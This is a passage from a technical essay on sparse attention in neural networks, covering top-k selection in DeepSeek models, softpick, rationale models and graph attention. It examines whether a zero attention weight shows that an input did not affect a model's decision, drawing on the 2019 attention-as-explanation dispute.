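| Item | Weight | Value | Rank by effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 2nd |
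| 2 | 0.1 | −2 | 3rd |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 4th |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1st |

The head's full output is 2.15. Keeping only the two top-ranked items, 4 and 1, gives 3.07 after rescaling, while keeping items 4 and 3 gives 2.21. Items 4 and 1 both have values above the full output, so keeping only those two raises it, whereas item 3 offsets item 4. Mirzanejad measured how much each choice changed the model's prediction using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The change was 133 times as large for items 4 and 1 as for items 4 and 3. He also proved that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

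The reason is that an item's usefulness depends on what else is in the set. Suppose the full output is 0, all items have equal weight, and the reader has already kept an item with value −2. Adding an item with value +1 gives an average of −0.5, and adding one with value −1 gives −1.5, so +1 is the better choice. If the kept item has value +2 instead, −1 is the better choice, so no single ranking of the items is right in both cases.

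Mirzanejad tested how often this happens in real models by taking individual heads from SmolLM2, Gemma and Qwen and trying all 10,626 ways of keeping 4 positions out of 24. Some other set had an error at least 10% lower than the top-ranked set in 55 of 60 cases for SmolLM2, 49 of 60 for Gemma and all 60 for Qwen. These are relative improvements, so some may be too small to matter. They are still a good reason not to present the k most important inputs as the k that best reproduce the output.

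### Ties, jumps and missing gradients

Softmax and α-entmax give equal weights to items with equal scores. Top-k masking can't always do this, because only one place may remain for two tied items. Tzachristas and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the item that comes first in the text. In Mirzanejad's example, items 1 and 3 have the same attention weight, so a top-2 mask on the weights would use this rule and keep item 1, the worse of the two.

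Near-ties cause a similar problem. With scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.59 and k = 2, the third item gets zero weight. If its score rises to 0.61, its weight jumps to 0.40 and the second item's drops from 0.40 to zero. Under sparsemax, the same change moves the third item's weight only from 0.193 to 0.207. This matters in practice because the 16th and 17th scores in the BERT measurements described earlier typically differed by less than 0.1. A trivial rewording of the input could easily change which items a top-16 list contains while barely changing the model's scores.

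The mask also complicates training because, as with α-entmax, an excluded item's score gets no training signal. To re-enter the support, the item has to score higher than one of the k items in it, whereas under α-entmax its score only has to pass the threshold.

Designers often have a small separate component, a selector, choose the items, and they have found several ways to train it:

- Lai and colleagues give the selector its own training objective, which is to match the main attention weights. They train it for a while before switching to sparse attention, since its early choices would otherwise be random, and they always include the block of text nearest the query.
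- *SAS* (2026) compares training on the selected blocks alone with training that also gives unselected blocks a signal based on their own content. The cheaper method starts out worse but reaches comparable final performance.
- *UNIQUE* (2026) replaces the hard cutoff with a soft gate during training, centred halfway between the k-th and the next score. In the running example, the centre would be 0.35. The item scoring 0.1 would get a clear signal and the one scoring −1.0 almost none. A soft gate never closes completely, so exact zeros appear only after a switch to the hard mask.

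### Top-k selection in deployed language models

Large language models now use top-k selection routinely, mainly to reduce the cost of long inputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in a model it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Before the main attention runs, a small component called the *lightning indexer* compares the current token with every earlier one. The indexer has a few heads of its own, and its score for an earlier token is

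Σ wⱼ × max(qⱼ · k, 0),

where qⱼ is the query of indexer head j, k is the earlier token's key, and wⱼ is a weight that depends on the current token. If two heads have weights of 1 and 0.5 and their dot products are 2 and −3, the score is 2, because the negative match counts as zero. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the main attention applies softmax to those alone. On a text of 128,000 tokens, this excludes about 98% of them.

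DeepSeek started from a dense model. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to predict the main attention weights summed over all heads. It then switched on the selection and trained both parts for another 15,000 steps. During this stage, the model was trained to predict text, while the indexer was still trained to match the model's attention. The resulting sparse model performed about as well as the dense one on short and long texts.

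The indexer still has to scan every earlier token, and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that on long texts it now takes up more of the time than the attention does. The same paper lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 as other users of DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek's own later models reduce the cost further:

| Model | What the indexer chooses from | Number kept | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 (2025) | single tokens | 2,048 | none |
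| V4 (2026) | entries that each stand for 4 tokens | 512 (Flash) or 1,024 (Pro) | the latest 128 tokens; layers that read the whole text in compressed form |
| V4.1-Flash (2026) | entries for 2 tokens in the first half of the model, single tokens in the second | 512 | the latest 128 tokens |

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each compressed entry is a learned mixture of eight neighbouring tokens and overlaps with the next entry. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) saves work by sharing selections between layers. Of the 38 layers that use selected entries, eight make a selection and the other 30 reuse one from an earlier layer. In the second half of the model, the first selection also creates a pool of up to 16,384 positions, and later layers search only that pool.

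None of this produces a readable explanation. A list of 2,048 tokens is several pages of text, and the model makes a new list for every token it processes. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 selecting layers in V4-Flash, so on a long text the model selects 10,752 entries for each new token, or more than ten million for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Softmax still gives every selected entry a positive weight, so the original problem remains on a smaller set. For a prompt shorter than 2,048 tokens, V3.2 excludes nothing.

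The exclusions are hard to interpret too. V4-Flash has another 20 layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of them, so a token that no indexer selects can still affect the answer. In V4.1-Flash, a later layer may give a token zero weight because an earlier layer left it out of the pool, or because the later layer is reusing a selection made for a different query.

Selecting whole blocks can also produce misleading zeros. According to *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), the MoBA method scores each block by its average key. If one token in a block of eight has a dot product of 8 with the query and the others have 0, the block's score is 1. It ranks below a block in which every token has a dot product of 1.5, so when only the higher-ranked block is selected, the token that best matches the query gets a weight of zero.

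### Windows and strides

Some models use a pattern of zeros that is fixed before any input is processed. A *sliding window* lets each token attend only to the tokens just before it, as in Mistral (2023). A *strided* pattern adds tokens at regular intervals, such as every 64th. Longformer and BigBird, two models for long documents, combine windows with a few global tokens that connect to every other token.

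The first two layers of V4.1-Flash use only a window of 128 tokens. In these layers, a word 200 positions back gets zero weight even if it is the answer to the question, while an irrelevant word next to the query always gets some weight. Like the zeros from a causal mask, these zeros reflect only position. Information from outside the window can still reach the query through contextualisation, since two such layers in a row can carry it about 250 positions.

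### Weights that need not sum to one

All the masks so far still force a head to distribute a total weight of one over whatever remains. Sigmoid and ReLU attention, which came up earlier in connection with attention sinks, drop that rule. So does the modified softmax from *Softpick*, known as softpick, which subtracts 1 from each exponential:

wᵢ = max(exp(zᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σ |exp(zⱼ) − 1|.

An item with a negative score gets zero weight but still counts in the denominator. The table applies these functions to the usual four scores, and to a case where every item matches badly:

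| Function | Weights for 1.0, 0.6, 0.1, −1.0 | Total | Weights if all four score −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.45, 0.30, 0.18, 0.06 | 1 | 0.25 each |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 0.39, 0.26, 0.16, 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.0066 each |
| Sigmoid | 0.73, 0.65, 0.52, 0.27 | 2.17 | 0.0067 each |
| ReLU | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 1.7 | 0 each |
| Softpick | 0.52, 0.25, 0.03, 0 | 0.81 | 0 each |

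Only ReLU and softpick give exact zeros. Sigmoid attention and the enlarged denominator let all of a head's weights get close to zero. DeepSeek-V4 enlarges the denominator by a number learned separately for each head.

The zeros from ReLU and softpick have one advantage over those from α-entmax and top-k: they don't depend on the other items' scores. Removing the second item can't give the fourth item weight, because the fourth item's score is still negative. However, ReLU and softpick do depend on where zero falls on the scale. Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves the weights from softmax, α-entmax and top-k unchanged, but ReLU and softpick would then exclude the third item as well.

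A *gated output* works like the gate for graph models described earlier, multiplying the head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) summarises experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which the average gate was about 0.12 and the share of attention on the first token fell from 47% to under 5%. Qwen3-Next, a language model from Alibaba, uses such gates. The attention itself stays dense. In short training runs that *Softpick* compares, 0.7% of the permitted weights were exactly zero with a gated output, against 92.7% with softpick. (Ordinary softmax had 0.2%, from rounding.)

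Softpick's attention maps are easier to read. In one example, a head that puts most of its weight on the first token under softmax gives no weight to any token in one text under softpick, and gives weight to only a few tokens in two others. The paper calls the maps more interpretable, but it bases this on their appearance and doesn't test whether they are more faithful.

The zeros also cause problems in larger models. Softpick performed about as well as softmax with 340 million parameters, but did worse on every benchmark with 1.8 billion. On a set of science questions, for instance, the larger softpick model scored 87.0%, compared with 90.1% for softmax. At the end of training, 20.9% of the larger softpick model's heads produced almost no output on at least 95% of tokens, compared with 9.1% in the smaller one.

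*Softpick* suggests a second cause, which it calls *underscoring*. Suppose one item scores 3 and all the others score −1. The others get zero weight, but each adds 0.63 to the denominator. The first item's weight is 0.75 when there are 10 others and 0.03 when there are 1,000. Softpick therefore removes the tail from the map but not the dilution. An excluded item can still change the output by lowering the weights of the items that remain.

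An obvious remedy is to leave the negative scores out of the denominator. Sood, Singh and Bansal tried this in October 2026, in *Underscoring the Problem*, and the model never got beyond random guessing. Training failed because the terms that cause underscoring also keep the denominator away from zero. A new model's scores are random and centred on zero, so in every layer some queries have only negative scores. Their weights and gradients are all zero. Other queries have a few barely positive scores, and dividing by such a tiny total produced gradients larger than 10¹².

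Sood and colleagues had more success with a compromise that keeps the full denominator when computing the weights but ignores the negative-score terms when computing the gradient. In models with 230 million parameters, this left 23 of 238 heads dead, compared with 29 for softpick. The model trained this way also retrieved a hidden passkey from texts of about 1,000 tokens every time, while the softpick model never did. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance could explain part of the difference, especially since a smaller softpick model had succeeded 99.8% of the time.

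Sood and colleagues' explanation of the failure may not be complete either. *Softpick* includes a version that drops the negative scores from both the weights and the gradient. That model did train, although it found the passkey in texts of about 4,200 tokens only 24.5% of the time, against 70.5% for softmax. Sood and colleagues kept the negative-score terms in the gradient in all their failed versions, and they acknowledge that their tests don't separate the effect of that choice from that of the small denominator.

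## What a zero weight shows about an input

The fourth premise is that an input with a weight of zero did not matter. This is easy to prove for a vector's effect on the output of one head, but it can be badly wrong for a word's effect on the final decision.

### Removing an item from one head

In the soup example, the scores are 0 for "The", 3 for "soup", 1 for "was" and 2 for "cold". Under 1.5-entmax, "soup" gets a weight of 0.83, "cold" gets 0.17 and the other two get zero. Removing items from the head while keeping the other scores and values fixed gives these outputs:

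| Items removed | Softmax output | 1.5-entmax output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.071 | 2.815 |
| "The" | 2.107 | 2.815 |
| "was" | 2.078 | 2.815 |
| "The" and "was" | 2.117 | 2.815 |

Removing an item with weight w under softmax divides every other weight by 1 − w, so the output almost always changes. Removing "The" and "was" under α-entmax doesn't move the threshold, so the other weights stay the same. The selective method in *EntmaxKV* relies on this fact. Items outside a top-k mask can also be removed without changing the other weights. Softpick is an exception, because its excluded items still count in the denominator.

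The guarantee covers all the excluded items together, because their zero weights add up to zero. Small softmax weights can have a large combined effect. In the invented review from earlier, each of 1,000 tail tokens had a negligible effect, but together they reversed the sign of the output.

For a single item, a zero weight shows little more than a tiny weight does. The earlier formula for the tail error implies that removing an item with a weight of 10⁻⁹ changes the output by a billionth of the distance between its value and the weighted mean of the other values.

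The guarantee also applies to removing an item, not to changing it. If a rewording raised the score of "was" from 1 to 2, "was" would get a weight of 0.13. But as long as its score stays below the cutoff, its value could be anything.

### Routes around a zero

Suppose a small model represents each word of "The soup was cold" as a number. An encoder replaces each number with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours. One attention head then takes a weighted average of the results, and a negative output means a complaint.

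| Word | Starting number | After the encoder | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| cold | −6 | −3 | 0 |

The output of −2 came entirely from "cold", which has a weight of zero. All the weight is on "was", which contributed nothing of its own. The removal argument still holds, because removing the *vector* at "cold" after the encoder has run leaves the output at −2. But deleting the *word* "cold" before the encoder runs changes the output to 0.

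A transformer has several other routes:

- Another head in the same layer can give the item a positive weight.
- A head in an earlier or later layer can do so too.
- The residual connection bypasses the attention weights.
- The position being updated supplies the query, so its contents help determine every weight in the head, whatever weight it gives itself.

A more careful reader could look for a chain of positive weights and residual connections from a word to the output. If there is no such chain, none of the word's content reached the output, but the word may still have affected the decision. Suppose a review contains "not good", and the first layer mixes "not" into "good" in a way that lowers the score of "good" in the second layer. The second layer then gives both words a weight of zero, so no chain leads from "not" to the output. But "good" got a weight of zero because "not" lowered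 its score, so deleting "not" restores that weight and changes the output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of the evidence about these routes comes from a dispute that began in 2019 and mainly concerned softmax. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the decision. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

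For the first, they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. These are average correlations between attention and gradient importance:

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Encoder that doesn't mix words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
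| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hospital notes on anaemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The ranges cover the two classes. A correlation of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on a little over two thirds of the pairs. The difference between the columns is good evidence that contextualisation causes much of the disagreement. Attention and importance agree fairly well when each vector represents only its own word.

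To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In the negative review where "waste" stood out, the typical shuffle moved the output by only 0.006. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model still scored the review 0.01. There were exceptions, such as when the model recognised diabetes from a patient's notes. Changing the weights did change that prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are very strong evidence.

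In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero in trained softmax models, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of the models attended over the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. In these models, zeroing the highest-weighted sentence left the predicted class unchanged in more than 85% of cases on each of four datasets. This is partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

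They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking the items by gradient changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking them by attention weight did. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often didn't change until most of the items had been removed. It changed much sooner when each word's vector drew only on its close neighbours, and sooner still in models with no encoder. In those last models, ranking by attention weight worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

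In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the search for alternative weights was too unconstrained, because it treated the weights as separate from the model that computed them and looked for a new set for each text. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so attention can provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation".

Their own experiments partly supported both sides. Making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) on 20 Newsgroups only from 0.942 to 0.934, so attention hardly matters there and the dataset is of little use for studying it. They then trained whole "adversarial" models that matched the original predictions with different attention weights, although the weights moved less far than in the earlier search. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple model that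 reads words without context. On IMDb, that model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights evidently contain information about which words are useful, though on the anaemia notes the adversarial weights did just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's decision depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one true account of that decision. They disagree with Jain and Wallace less than the papers' titles suggest.

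### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Seven years later, there is still no agreed answer. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) calls the controversy ongoing, though it also describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation of a model's workings. That is one physics group's reading of the field. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is more critical, stressing that different sets of weights can produce the same model output. *Warranted Attention* (2026) notes that a weight is the proportion read from an item and doesn't measure how strongly the item supports a particular prediction. Most people on either side could probably accept that distinction.

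*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) reviews attention-based models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. Most of the studies it covers that used explanation methods specific to the model still relied on attention weights.

But the 2019 objections helped move researchers from looking at weights to intervening on heads, for example by switching them off, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* names two standard methods for transformers. Both follow information through layers, which a single heat map can't do. Attention rollout averages each layer's grid of weights with a grid that links every position to itself, to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. Relevance propagation sends the predicted class's score backwards through the attention and feed-forward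 parts of the model.

Researchers who rely on attention weights now often check them by removing inputs. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes the sentences of a legal case with the highest weights and checks whether the prediction changes. *CVTA* (2026), which forecasts irregular time series, compares the effect of masking the three most attended variables with that of masking the three least attended, and concludes that its weights are faithful.

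*Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) ran a deletion test on 200 medical questions. Deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights in BERT's last layer produced a drop of 0.294, compared with 0.159 for attention rollout, a more elaborate method. The largest drop, 0.328, came from deleting the tokens ranked highest by a sparse model's own selection score. Deleting the tokens that score ranked lowest produced a drop of 0.006. This last result comes closest to testing the fourth premise, which concerns the lowest-ranked inputs, because a large drop from deleting the top tokens doesn't rule out important inputs further down.

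### Does sparsity bring attention closer to the inputs?

Jain and Wallace suggested sparse attention as a remedy, because when a model explicitly selects a few inputs, those inputs are responsible for its output by design. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparsity among the changes proposed to make attention-based explanations more faithful or plausible.

Meister and colleagues tested this idea on three of the same datasets: IMDb, 20 Newsgroups and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains single sentences from film reviews. They trained recurrent models and small transformers with two layers of one head each. To vary the sparsity, they used *sparsegen*, which returns the point p on the simplex that minimises

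Σ (pᵢ − g(z)ᵢ)² − λ Σ pᵢ²,

where g transforms the scores and λ is below 1. If g leaves the scores unchanged, collecting the terms in pᵢ² shows that this is sparsemax applied to z/(1 − λ). A λ of 0 is therefore plain sparsemax, and a higher λ stretches the scores and produces more zeros.

They first measured how many words influence each internal vector. For each vector, they computed the gradient-based influence of every word, then divided the entropy of these influences by the maximum possible entropy. A value of 0 means one word has all the influence, and 1 means all words have equal influence.

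| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a review of 179 words, a value of 0.71 corresponds to about 40 equally influential words. A sparse map that highlights five positions could therefore involve most of the review. The value is lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, though most of the differences are small. The table therefore doesn't support the suggestion by Meister and colleagues that sparsity may increase this mixing.

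In a separate experiment, Meister and colleagues pushed a recurrent model's attention weights almost as far from the originals as possible. When they kept the rest of the model fixed, its accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76, but when they retrained the whole model, accuracy stayed at 0.90. The retrained encoder had probably moved the useful information to the positions that now had the weight.

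### A contradiction in the published results

The next question was whether sparser attention makes the decision depend on fewer words. Meister and colleagues computed the entropy of each word's importance for the final output and correlated it with λ:

| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

All six correlations are negative. Since a higher λ means sparser attention, the entropy of word importance falls as attention gets sparser, and influence becomes more concentrated. But Meister and colleagues write that the entropy increases with sparsity. The contradiction remains in the version they published in the 2021 ACL proceedings, which has the same numbers, the same sentence and the same definition of λ.

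Either the table's signs or the sentence must be wrong, and the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell which. If the table is right, this result favours sparse attention, but only weakly, because a correlation shows the direction of a trend and not its size. The plotted entropies stay high at every level of sparsity, so in either case the finding still holds that sparse attention doesn't reveal a small set of decisive words.

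### Why the correlation falls

Lastly, Meister and colleagues repeated the comparison between attention and importance. On IMDb, the correlation with word importance fell as they raised λ, which they found surprising and took as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful. Their appendix compares softmax with sparsemax on all three datasets. These are the correlations with gradient importance:

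| Model and dataset | Words: softmax | Words: sparsemax | Internal vectors: softmax | Internal vectors: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

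In the comparisons for words, including those that use the leave-one-out measure, the correlation is lower with sparsemax in seven and higher in five. The fall on IMDb is therefore not a general rule.

Part of the fall may also come from the measure. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's τ that lowers the result when one ranking has ties and the other doesn't. Suppose a text has 100 words, of which ten have different positive weights and 90 have zero, and every word has a different importance. Of the 4,950 pairs of words, 4,005 are tied at zero weight and 945 are not tied. Even if the ten words with positive weights are the ten most important, in the right order, the correlation is only √(945/4,950), or 0.44. With five such words, it is 0.31. More zeros can therefore lower the correlation without making the attention less faithful.

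The results for internal vectors are much clearer, at least in the recurrent models, where sparsemax raised the correlation to 0.97 or 0.98. The removal argument predicts this because these models have one attention step and the vectors can affect the output only through it, so a vector with zero weight must also have zero importance. In the transformers, the leave-one-out correlation for internal vectors was at most 0.25 even with sparsemax, possibly because the vectors can also affect the output by other routes.

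So sparse attention can identify which internal vectors a simple model used, but not which words those vectors came from. The experiments are small, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention hardly mattered on one of the three datasets. Still, the experiments give no reason to accept the fourth premise for words.

### Explanation as a communication game

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) reports a more favourable result for sparse attention. Its game has three players. A *classifier* makes a decision about a text. An *explainer* picks some words from the text as a message. A *layperson* sees only the message, without the word order, and tries to guess the classifier's decision. The *communication success rate* is the share of texts for which the guess matches the decision, whether or not the decision was correct.

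In most of the experiments, the layperson was a simple linear model that Treviso and Martins trained on the messages. Keeping it simple matters, because a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. On IMDb, ten random words gave a success rate of 67.3%, the ten words with the highest gradient scores gave 86.3%, and the ten with the highest softmax weights gave 93.1%. For a model with sparsemax, they sent every word with a positive weight, which came to 12.9 words on average, and the success rate was 93.2%. (Strictly, rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, and the softmax and sparsemax models are different classifiers.)

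The success rate rose at first as messages got longer, then fell. A message containing the whole text gives the layperson no information about how the classifier reached its decision.

Treviso and Martins then replaced the linear model with people. Two annotators each saw messages for 200 IMDb reviews as a shuffled cloud of words:

| How the words were chosen | Average number of words | Success rate with people |
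|---|---|---|
| Five highest softmax weights | 5 | 89.25% |
| Five highest sparsemax weights | 5 | 89.00% |
| All words with weight under sparsemax | 12.8 | 87.75% |
| All words with weight under 1.5-entmax | 27.2 | 86.50% |
| Five highest gradient scores | 5 | 73.50% |
| Explainer trained together with a layperson | 2.7 | 96.75% |

People did about equally well with the softmax row and the 12.8-word sparsemax row, which differ by six answers out of 400. With exact zeros, the designer didn't have to choose the number of words, but the resulting lists were longer than five words.

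On natural language inference, the zero weights helped slightly. People identified 72.0% of the model's decisions from four words chosen with softmax, 72.25% from an average of 8.0 words chosen with sparsemax, and 75.25% from an average of 12.9 words chosen with 1.5-entmax. They also saw the whole second sentence in this task, so they needed the chosen words less.

### Why both results can be right

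The two studies measure different things. Meister and colleagues test faithfulness to the inputs by comparing attention with each word's effect on the model. Treviso and Martins measure whether a reader can recover the model's decision, which they call a criterion of how plausible an explanation is.

A word can pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive because of its last sentence, but the message contains "excellent" and "great" from the opening. A reader will guess "positive", even if deleting both words would not have changed the classifier's output. The opposite can happen too. In the example where the encoder moved the content of "cold" to "was", the attention map would put "was" in the message, and nobody could guess a complaint from that word.

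For one positive review of a documentary, the sparsemax message had nine words, among them "excellent", "great", "besides", "china" and "is", while the trained explainer in the last row of the table sent only "great" and "excellent". The shorter message is easier to read, but an explainer with access to the decision could send positive words like these whether or not the classifier used them.

To guard against this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words from the messages and, by the end of training, showed the explainer the classifier's decision only 20% of the time. When the explainer always saw the decision, the success rate with a linear layperson on IMDb validation data rose from 98.52% to 99.92%, and the explainer used a much narrower set of words. They conclude that the success rate doesn't capture the quality of an explanation.

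They also argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, since the mechanism that selects the words also influences the decision. This is true of the vectors that attention combines, but their classifiers run a recurrent encoder first, so an unselected word can still influence the decision by changing the vector of a selected word.

Usefulness to a reader still matters. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) explicitly aims for plausibility, adding the entropy of the attention weights to the training loss so that attention becomes more concentrated. This doesn't produce exact zeros, and a plausible map doesn't need them, but it is a mistake to present such a map as proof of what the model ignored.

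### Rationale models

When an encoder mixes information between words before attention selects among them, a word with zero weight can still affect the output. *Rationale models* address this by selecting words first. One network, the selector, processes the text and marks each word as in or out. A separate classifier receives only the selected words, so an unselected word can't reach its decision through another head, a residual connection or a neighbouring vector.

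Treviso and Martins compare two such models. In the Bernoulli model, which Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, the selector gives each word a probability and draws a yes or no at random. This choice has no useful gradient, so training is harder because it has to estimate one from random samples. The HardKuma model, which Bastings and colleagues proposed in 2019, draws a number from a distribution that can return exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. The in-between values let ordinary gradients through during training. Sparsemax needs no random sampling.

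On IMDb, the models performed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Average words selected | Success rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax attention | 91.5% | 12.8 | 87.75% |
| HardKuma | 91.1% | 24.3 | 83.75% |
| Bernoulli | 87.0% | 39.4 | 79.00% |

The rationale models give the stronger guarantee about unselected words, but people found their messages harder to use, perhaps because they were longer. On natural language inference, people had a higher success rate with HardKuma than with any other automatic method, 79.25% from 6.4 words. HardKuma's classifier for that task had a different and more accurate design, so the selection method may explain only part of this result.

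Even a rationale model doesn't fully establish the fourth premise, because the selector still reads the whole text. For example, the selector could learn to pass on "good" when a review doesn't contain "not", and a comma when it does. The classifier could then learn that a comma means a negative review. In that case "not" decides the outcome even though the classifier never receives it. To catch this, one has to delete the unselected word from the original text and rerun both the selector and the classifier.

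## Attention over the neighbours in a graph

Attention weights of exactly zero seem well suited to graphs, because many links in real graphs are useless for the task. For instance, a paper may cite another only for a statistical method, and that citation is weak evidence of the citing paper's topic.

Suppose a graph attention network has to predict the topic of paper i, and paper j is one of its neighbours. The network first computes an attention score for the link:

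score(i, j) = a · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ, hⱼ]).

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two papers' vectors, joined end to end. W is a learned matrix, a is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. As described earlier, softmax then normalises the scores over i's neighbourhood, and the weighted sum becomes i's new vector.

This formula is from GATv2, a 2022 revision by Brody and colleagues of the original graph attention network (GAT). GAT applied LeakyReLU last, so its score was an increasing function of one number for i plus one number for j. The number for i is the same for all its neighbours, so any two nodes rank their shared neighbours in the same order. If two papers both cite A and B, and A gets more weight than B for one paper, it also does for the other, whatever the papers are about.

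In both versions, a low score is the only way to mark a link as noise, and softmax turns any finite score into a positive weight. Suppose a node has one relevant neighbour that scores 2 and nine irrelevant ones that score 0 (ignoring the node's link to itself). The relevant neighbour gets a weight of 0.45 and each of the others gets 0.06, so the nine together get 0.55. If the relevant neighbour's value is 1 and the others' values are −1, the output is −0.10, which has the wrong sign. With two irrelevant neighbours instead of nine, the relevant one would get 0.79. Under 1.5-entmax, a score gap of 2 is enough to give the relevant neighbour all the weight, even with nine irrelevant ones.

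### How graphs differ from text

Many nodes have fewer than ten neighbours. Naber (2023), in the Delft master's thesis *Sparse & Interpretable Graph Attention Networks*, lists 10,556 directed links among the 2,708 documents in Cora. A document therefore has about four neighbours on average, which makes five items to attend to when it is included. Some graphs are denser, such as Amazon Photo, a network of products where the average is 31.

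A long tail is less of a problem with so few items, but the weights may not distinguish them much. The effective number of neighbours, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures how evenly the weights are spread. For models whose attention was in effect softmax, *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) reports 4.72 on Cora and 5.43 on PubMed, another citation network. Equal weights would give about 4.9 and 5.5, so the trained attention was close to a plain average, and ranking a paper's citations by weight would mean ranking near-ties.

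When a graph transformer lets every node attend to every other, instead of only to nodes it is linked to, its attention need not follow the graph. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) combined the attention weights of such models over all layers and heads, and found that the resulting patterns did not tend to match the original graph. On graphs where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, different models performed about equally well with distinct patterns of information flow.

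In a graph, information crosses only one link per layer, so nodes take in context more slowly than words do in text. Two layers are enough, though, for a node to receive information from its neighbours' neighbours. As in text, a neighbour given zero weight can then still influence the node through another neighbour.

### A learned Tsallis index

In Learnable Tsallis Graph Attention (LTGA), da Costa and Modenesi replaced softmax with the *q-softmax*. Let z_max be the highest score in the neighbourhood. The weight of neighbour j is

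wⱼ = e_q(zⱼ − z_max) / Σ e_q(zₖ − z_max), where e_q(x) = max(1 + (q − 1)x, 0)^(1/(q−1)).

At q = 1, e_q is the ordinary exponential and the result is softmax. For q above 1, a neighbour gets zero exactly when its score is at least 1/(q − 1) below the highest. For q below 1 there are no zeros, and low-scoring neighbours keep more weight than under softmax. (The convention varies. In a review by the same researchers, *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the definition of e_q runs the other way, so zeros come from q below 1.)

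The q-softmax resembles α-entmax, but instead of searching for the threshold that makes the weights sum to one, it takes its cutoff from the top score alone and divides by the total afterwards. For the scores used earlier, 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −1.0, the weights are:

| Function | Weights |
|---|---|
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 |
| q-softmax, q = 2 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.06, 0 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10, 0 |
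| q-softmax, q = 1.5 | 0.51, 0.33, 0.16, 0 |

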